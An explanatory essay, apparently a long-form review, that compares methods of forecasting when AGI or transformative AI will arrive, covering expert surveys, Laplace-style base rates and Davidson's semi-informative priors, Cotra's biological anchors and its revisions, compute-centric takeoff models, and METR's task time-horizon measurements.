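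The geometric mean is better if the doubter has good grounds, because the ordinary mean ignores most of what she knows. But if she is merely overconfident, the geometric mean gives her mistake far too much influence. It also doesn't work for this survey, because many people answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole product zero. An analyst can replace extreme answers with milder ones first, but then the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean would if every answer below 10% were raised to 10% and every answer above 90% were lowered to 90%. Those changes would remove a lot of the differences in opinion, especially as half the respondents had to name the years for exactly 10% and 90%.

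He chose to take the median probability for each year. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the 26-year difference in the table comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, rather than from taking medians. When Adamczewski applied his method to the two groups separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones, 2047 and 2116 respectively. Pooling the groups had to produce a date in between.

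Using the median instead of the mean makes the curve steeper. Under the original method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, so adding those answers should have pushed the 80% date later. Instead it moved seven years earlier, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. A minority of researchers think full automation is extremely remote, and they hold the mean down for centuries after most of their colleagues are nearly certain. At early dates, a few people who expect HLMI very soon pull the mean up, while the median stays low. Pooling and the median therefore both moved the 20% date later.

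Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and there may be no right answer. His histograms for FAOL by 2100 show one cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. The mean is a little under 50%, a view few of them hold.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's date for AGI

The Expert Survey draws a new sample of researchers each time. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month. The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part, and the groups often disagree. In spring 2026, the institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

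In the same survey, the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. (Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.) The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when the chance assuming AGI arrives this century reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. On that assumption, they gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between the two, so the year is about 2057.

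To see how rough that date is, imagine a panel of three. Their chances of AGI before 2100 are 100%, 80% and 60%, and their chances that it comes by 2050, if it comes, are 90%, 50% and 30%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panel's median overall chance of AGI by 2050 depends on who gave which answer:

| | Person who says 100% | Person who says 80% | Person who says 60% | Median overall chance |
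|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100% × 90% = 90% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 60% × 30% = 18% | 40% |
| Case 2 | 100% × 50% = 50% | 80% × 30% = 24% | 60% × 90% = 54% | 50% |
| Case 3 | 100% × 30% = 30% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 30% |

In the first case, the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, and multiplying the medians gives the right answer. This pattern seems the most natural, so 2057 is probably close to the right answer, but nobody could confirm that from the published medians alone.

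LEAP's date of 2057 is ten years later than the Expert Survey's 2047, even though LEAP's experts answered two and a half years later and their milestone is in some ways easier, since it leaves out physical work and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. The two surveys differed in their respondents, their questions and how they combined the answers. Any of these differences could account for the ten-year gap, so it doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical.

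### Disagreement and the direction of change

The surveys show that researchers disagree widely. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048. The range for 2103 was 25% to 100%. The published graphs can hide this disagreement because the narrow band around the average curve shows only the uncertainty in the average. That band shrinks as more people respond, even if they agree no more than before.

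AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree with one another. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

LEAP's experts also disagree. On the question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of them gave a chance of 81% or more by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across all the questions in LEAP's first report, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which the median shows.

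Some of the apparent disagreement in the Expert Survey comes from the questions, since the pooled results mix people who saw different ones. Adamczewski notes that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", which is a fair description of the exact dates. But people who answered identical questions also disagreed widely. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. As AI Impacts concedes, with views this varied, most individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate, although the group might still do better.

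Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asks nearly identical questions in each round, so any bias in the wording should affect every round in much the same way. Between 2022 and 2023 the dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved closer. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts from 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six venues instead of two, but this made no notable difference to opinion.

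The size of the shift is harder to interpret. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Yet for 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of just one year, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

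AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 under a title that ends "sooner than we thought", but the forecast for at least one milestone had moved later. In 2023 the forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median in the 2024 survey was about 2054, and that AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

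LEAP can track changes more directly because it surveys the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of these participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered it by more than one level.

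## Estimating arrival from historical frequencies

Surveys collect beliefs about where AI is heading. Forecasters can instead set aside everything known about current AI and estimate when AGI will arrive from how often comparable things have happened. Psychologists call this the outside view. To estimate how long a new kitchen will take, for example, a homeowner can ignore the builder's plan and look up how long other people's kitchens took.

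There are no previous AGIs from which to calculate a frequency. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that this is a reason to rely less on the outside view, which works best when there have been many similar cases. It quotes someone who thought the opposite, that the outside view was the only option because no one has ever observed an AGI takeoff. There is, however, an old formula for estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

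### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

The same reasoning covers an event that has not occurred in n trials. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n gives the chance that the next m trials fail too, so the chance of at least one success in those m trials is

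1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that makes 70 failed years, and the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 1 − 71/81, or 12%. But one could also start counting in 2012, when a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the current era of deep learning. Then n is 14, and the chance is 1 − 15/25, or 40%.

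| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial Revolution | 4% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain becomes affordable | 27% |
| 2012 | Deep learning takes off | 40% |

The rule doesn't specify which start date to use. A late one is defensible, since researchers in 1960 had computers so limited that their failure is weak evidence about today's prospects. But picking 2012 because AI began to work well then uses the kind of detail that the outside view was supposed to leave out.

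The choice of trial matters even more. Counting months instead of years barely changes the answer now (from 1956 it would be 12.5%), but counting effort instead of time changes it a lot. Suppose each trial is a year of one researcher's work and the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year. In ten years, the total work ever done on AI will be about 2.8 times what it is today. With so many trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of AGI within ten years roughly equal to the share of that total done in those ten years, which is 1 − 1/2.8, or about 65%. If each trial is instead a fixed amount of computation, and the total used so far doubles every year, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI next year and a 99.9% chance within ten years.

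A worse problem is that Laplace's rule starts with far too high a probability. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance that the first will succeed. Counting each year as a trial, the researchers at Dartmouth would have concluded that they had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this is why the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* removes the dependence on the unit of time, but warns that the rule will still do badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The count from 2012 may well be such a case.

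### Davidson's semi-informative prior

A prior is the probability a person assigns before looking at the specific evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson (2021) tried to build a more sensible prior for AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year only how much research effort and computation was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

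His main change was to replace Laplace's 50% with a much lower chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/k, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(k + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(k + n + m − 1).

Setting k to 2 gives Laplace's rule again, but Davidson preferred 300. There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With k set to 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule would have given 20%.

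The start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low, because a few decades of failure barely change the estimate of someone who already expected AGI to take centuries. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises Laplace's estimate from 20% to 43%, but Davidson's only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

Another input, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how firmly a forecaster holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is equivalent to pretending that one success and one failure occurred before the count began. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success.

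He then adjusted for the field's growth. US research as a whole had expanded by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% increase in AI research as one trial. According to his preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by 11% a year, which gives nearly three trials a year instead of one.

For computation, he needed an exchange rate. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test fell 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Research effort roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treated a 1% increase in research as worth a 5% increase in computation, so that every 20% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system counted as a trial. (The computation estimate also draws on comparisons with the human brain, which belong with models built on computing power.)

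| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

These are chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2021. To combine them, Davidson gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely.

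To see how the shift works in a simpler case, suppose someone thinks first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 are equally plausible. The chance of 64 years without AGI is 12% if the right value is 1/10, 61% if it is 1/100 and 94% if it is 1/1000. After 64 years without AGI, the weights on these values are therefore 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If the weights had stayed equal, it would have been 9.5%.

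Davidson acknowledges that he set the starting weights by intuition, so the 8% is one thoughtful person's opinion about history and not a measurement. The report is generally candid about how much of it is judgement.

### The same method today

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole model with current inputs, but Davidson calculated in advance how continued failure to develop AGI would change his estimate. With no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he says that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 roughly halves the original figure.

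The calendar-year version is easy to update by hand. With 70 failures and ten years left, the chance is 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen.

Updating the computation version exposes a weakness. Davidson's assumptions imply about 220 trials between 1956 and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. If the largest training run now uses 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's did, another 38 trials have failed since then. With k still at 300, a further thousandfold increase over the next ten years would give a 6% chance of AGI, and a millionfold increase would give 12%.

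The method therefore counts the systems that learned to write software and prove famous theorems only as 38 failed attempts. Davidson acknowledged that it ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching. In 2021 he thought this limitation made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It is much harder to argue now that they are nowhere near, and the limitation may make the figures for the next few years too low.

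Another objection is to treating research as a series of trials. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Epoch AI's explainer thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI whose odds have anything to do with later ones, and called the approach useless. Research obviously isn't a series of identical trials, but Davidson argues that the results depend far more on the inputs than on that assumption. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When he gave those models the same chance of AGI within the first century as the simple model, their yearly chances after about 50 years were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are this close only because the models leave open how many steps remain. Someone who is confident that ten hard steps remain, or only one, should get a very different answer.

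### Choosing what to compare AGI with

The most important input is the first-trial probability, which Davidson based on four reference classes, or groups of past cases.

| Reference class | What Davidson counted | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of research fields | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in 10,000 years | At most 9% |
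| Other major technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten in progress, with fewer than one success expected every 20 years | At most 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved each year | 6% |

He relied most on the ambitious goals, such as nuclear power and heavier-than-air flight. But he knew of those 11 cases because they had succeeded, and he had to guess how far to correct for that. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. That list would suggest a far longer wait, although one ambition on it, flying to the moon, has been achieved.

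Even people who agree on the reference class can get very different answers from it. Davidson counts two transformative changes, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is 0.02% a year. But if such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, most of the probability falls in recent times. Davidson used that assumption to put the chance of another one in 1957 at between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40, which is roughly 40 to 125 times higher. The economist Robin Hanson has a model that treats farming and industry as jumps in economic growth and AI as the next one. Because it has only two past jumps to draw on, his model is closer to an analogy than to a frequency.

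The conjectures provide the best data but are probably the least comparable to AGI. The rate of 1 in 170 also comes from a time when human mathematicians did all the work, so it may no longer hold.

Sceptics often class AGI with past predictions that the world was about to end or change beyond recognition. Those have mostly been wrong, which suggests that the chance of AGI is near zero. But a correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. People also disagree about which predictions belong in the class. A commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* questioned why it included nuclear winter among failed scientific predictions. Nuclear winter is predicted to follow a nuclear war, which hasn't happened.

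Another commenter there imagined meeting a bear. Most land mammals are not dangerous, but most large predators are, and a bear belongs to both classes. People have met a great many bears, so they can judge the danger from the record for bears alone. But there are no past cases of AGI, so forecasters have to use broader classes, and each one leaves out something that might matter.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that versions of it arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats a figure like 8% as a degree of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals, but cannot solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of AGI.

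### How much the evidence has to do

A prior built this way can still be useful. The questions in Tetlock's tournaments also belonged to several reference classes, and starting from one of them still helped, since the alternative was often a vivid story with no base rate. The danger is claiming too much for the method. Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for all sorts of reasoning, including the feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction, and so give hunches the credibility of forecasts based on real frequencies.

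Davidson's numbers count against the common hunch that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing to build it since 1956. Someone who gave the first trial a 1/1000 chance of success would have lowered the chance per trial only to 1/1064 by 2021. Their 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 would come almost entirely from what they believed before the research began. Davidson concluded that the record of failure can justify doubting estimates above about 15%, but cannot by itself justify an estimate below 5%.

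The prior also shows how strong the specific evidence needs to be. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Definitions of AGI differ, but someone who moves from Davidson's updated 4.6% for 2036 to 50% has gone from odds of about 21 to 1 against to even odds. That requires evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Four or five independent findings that each double the odds would be about enough. But findings about AI are seldom independent, because the same growth in computing power lies behind many of them.

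A sceptic also needs strong evidence to confidently dismiss AGI by 2036. Lowering the probability from 4.6% to 0.1% takes evidence that is 48 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then as if it does.

Evidence can justify raising or lowering the estimate only if the estimate doesn't already include it. The central estimate from calendar years alone was 4%, and much of the rise to 8% came from counting the growth of research and computation. Anyone who starts from 8% has already counted that growth and can't cite it again as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

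## Estimating arrival from the computing power required

Davidson's prior counts growth in computation as further attempts at AGI, but includes no estimate of how much computation AGI might need. An earlier report from the same organisation, Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when somebody could afford it (Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020). "Transformative" meant having an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, with annual economic growth rising from about 3% to 30%. In practice, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do.

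She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs at the time used about 10²³ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### Six guesses at the requirement

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce it. The answer depends on when the count starts.

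Cotra put the brain's processing at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, so a lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ operations. But machines need far more practice than people. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. So Cotra multiplied by 1,000, a figure she calls somewhat arbitrary, which gave 10²⁷. She then reduced the probability of amounts small enough that companies could easily have tried them already, and this raised the median to 10²⁸.

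One could also count the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Most animals have been tiny, so she assumed the average ancestor had the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time, over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Three more estimates use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times as many as the brain. A typical neural network that does this much processing would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks with more parameters need more training examples. The total computation is

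operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about a second, but for learning to run a company it might be years. Her median of 10³¹ is roughly 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³), where 32 is the horizon in seconds and 3 × 10¹³ is the number of examples. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

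The genome estimate keeps the brain-like processing and a horizon of years, but limits the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
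| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. The running total of the weights, from the top row down, passes 50% halfway through the medium-horizon row, so her median requirement is roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

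### Where the curves meet

Those requirements are based on the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the trends that Cotra assumed would make them possible to meet. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

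For each year, the model calculates the probability that the largest training run could supply the required computing power. The probability is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. It crosses 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations in all. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms of 2020. The medium-horizon requirement is 7.3 orders of magnitude higher. Together, the three trends make effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. By this rough calculation, it reaches the requirement after 7.3 × 2.6 ≈ 19 years, in 2044. The full model, which also limits spending and algorithmic gains and spreads each requirement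 over a wide range, gives a date eight years later.

The same arithmetic shows how much an error in the requirement matters. If effective computation grows tenfold every *g* years, a requirement that is *k* orders of magnitude higher delays arrival by *k* × *g* years. At Cotra's growth rate, going from the short horizon to the long one raises the requirement by seven orders of magnitude and delays arrival by 18 years. Going from the human lifetime estimate to the evolution estimate delays it by more than 30 years. On these assumptions, *g* rises to nearly four years once spending reaches its limit around 2042.

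### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Most of the change came from a lower estimate of the computing power required. She now thought that AI would only need to automate AI research, because it could then quickly develop systems to do everything else. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought AI research could be learned with short horizons. She also gave significant weight to a horizon of about one second, which corresponds to a model that simply predicts text. Compared with the 32 seconds she had used for short horizons, that lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about four years of growth at her original rate.

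Cotra also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed, which moves the estimated arrival another 2.6 years earlier. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research on chips and algorithms than her simple trend lines allowed for.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds a feedback loop to Cotra's original trends, which don't depend on what AI can do. In his model, more effective computation produces systems that can do a larger share of human tasks. His central estimate is that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective computation, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Systems that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms add to the work of human researchers, and useful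 systems attract investment. Both make effective computation grow faster, so AI can do still more of the research. At 2.5-fold growth a year, four orders of magnitude would take ten years. In Davidson's model, they take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran the model in 2025 and shows how much its forecast depends on its inputs. The original model predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040. Epoch AI's newer measurements of growth moved that date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computing requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² and on its own moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across a range of scenarios was 2030. But the 2.5% is an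 educated guess. Crox considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admits that the figure is hard to ground in data.

### Replacing biology with scaling laws

Epoch AI's "direct approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates the computation required from scaling laws rather than from the brain. These are formulas, fitted to past models, that relate computation to how well a model predicts text. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some minimum error. The gap between a model's error and this minimum measures how far its writing differs from human writing. As the gap shrinks, an ideal judge has to read more text to tell the two apart. The argument is that if the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers as well as scientists can. The computation that makes the gap this small should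 then be enough to automate the work, and may be more than enough, since a system could do the job without imitating people so closely.

This method is also sensitive to one input, a guess at how much less perceptive human judges are than ideal ones. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the gap shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.154, so passing for human over a text ten times as long takes 10^(1/0.154) times as much computation, or 6.5 orders of magnitude more. If human judges need ten times as much text as ideal ones, the computation required falls by 6.5 orders of magnitude, almost the whole distance between Cotra's short and long horizons. The method also assumes that a formula fitted to ordinary text still holds for scientific papers and for far larger models.

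Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models based on computation now fall in the 2030s.

### Does the brain say anything about the date?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the biological comparison provides no useful information about timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* paraphrases him as saying that people have kept making such estimates, that they have never worked, and that somebody will publish another one putting AGI 30 years away two years before the end of the world. He expected new methods to change how much computation AI needs in ways that a steady efficiency trend would not capture.

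Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. In his view, she was estimating when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, not predicting that they would build it that way, and a better idea could only bring the date forward. Another of his essays summarises this defence in its title, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

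That is a reasonable use of the model, but the upper limit is less certain than it looks. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, warns that the evolution estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude because it counts only what happened inside animals' brains, while a simulation of evolution would also need a world for the animals to live in. Cotra thought people could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, but she left the figure high as "an easy fudge" to cover things she hadn't counted.

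A 2022 discovery gave Yudkowsky's side a better example than any in the original debate. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers got more from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. That should bring transformative AI closer, but it pushed the date back in Cotra's framework, which bases the model's size on the brain's, because each parameter now seemed to need more data. Commenters on her update asked how more efficient training could delay AI. It could if a model had to be as big as a brain. But another commenter pointed out that a brain can't get more data without a longer life or faster neurons, so it may be larger than a machine of equal ability would have to be.

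Even unlimited computation might not be enough. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would work with the algorithms of 2020, but she could see how someone might say a third. Her estimates also assume that the necessary data will be available. One commenter compared the 22 trillion data points in her median estimate with roughly 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. Audio, video and human feedback could fill some of the gap, and developers can use extra computation to make up for limited data, though this costs more.

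### Which inputs held up

Cotra's forecasts of training spending and hardware were nearly right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She assumed a $1 billion training run for 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, cost $400 million to train. She left out the trend towards longer training runs, which added to the growth in computing power.

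Cotra's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her main source was the image-recognition result that Davidson also used for his prior, in which the computing power needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because progress on a narrow test might overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

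The threefold figure is fairly well supported, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, but for a different quantity, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an ability falls once some model has it.

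The hand calculation shows how the error changed the estimated arrival date. The middle row of this table changes only the efficiency of algorithms, from 2020 onwards. The last row also uses the measured growth in computation after 2025.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Time per tenfold increase | Medium-horizon requirement met | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
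| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions) | 2.6 years | 2044 | 8 years |
| 5.6-fold (algorithms improve threefold) | 1.3 years | 2032 | 4 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured growth) | 1.0 year | 2030 | 3 years |

(Astral Codex Ten puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold, but it gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical computation alone. Her doubling times imply 2.5-fold, which is also the figure Crox gives for Davidson's original model.)

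Correcting one input moves the date by 12 years, a bigger shift than a thousandfold error in the requirement causes. The last row depends on growth in spending that can't continue for long. Crox estimates that after about 2030 each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. If spending levelled off then, while hardware improved by 35% a year and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the delay in the last column would be about five years instead of three.

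Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single values rather than ranges for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. The 10% chance by 2031 therefore reflected her uncertainty about how much computing power would be required, but not about how fast hardware and algorithms would improve.

The requirement itself remains untested. With Epoch AI's growth figures, Davidson's model gives a date around 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this is in line with current opinion, but the agreement is weak confirmation because current opinion draws on the same trends. Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Astral Codex Ten therefore mistakenly considers the short-horizon estimate ruled out on the grounds that AI can already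 do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. If models trained largely to predict the next word can complete a day's work, that is evidence for short horizons. On the measured growth rate, effective computation won't reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ until about 2027.

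## Extrapolating task length and the speed of AI research

The AI Futures Project started its forecasts from what AI can do, rather than from the computing power used to develop it. It used METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and estimated when the trend would reach the work of an AI company's own programmers. During 2026, the project came to rely more on estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Its forecasts have changed a lot, and it has published its reasons for each change.

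### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task on which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the system runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the system's probability of success, which falls from nearly 100% on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones. The horizon is the task length at which that probability is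 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a system with even odds on eight-hour tasks has odds of 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours.

The curve doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

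How fast the horizon grows depends on which models and tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports these doubling times, in days:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 (reusing old results for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
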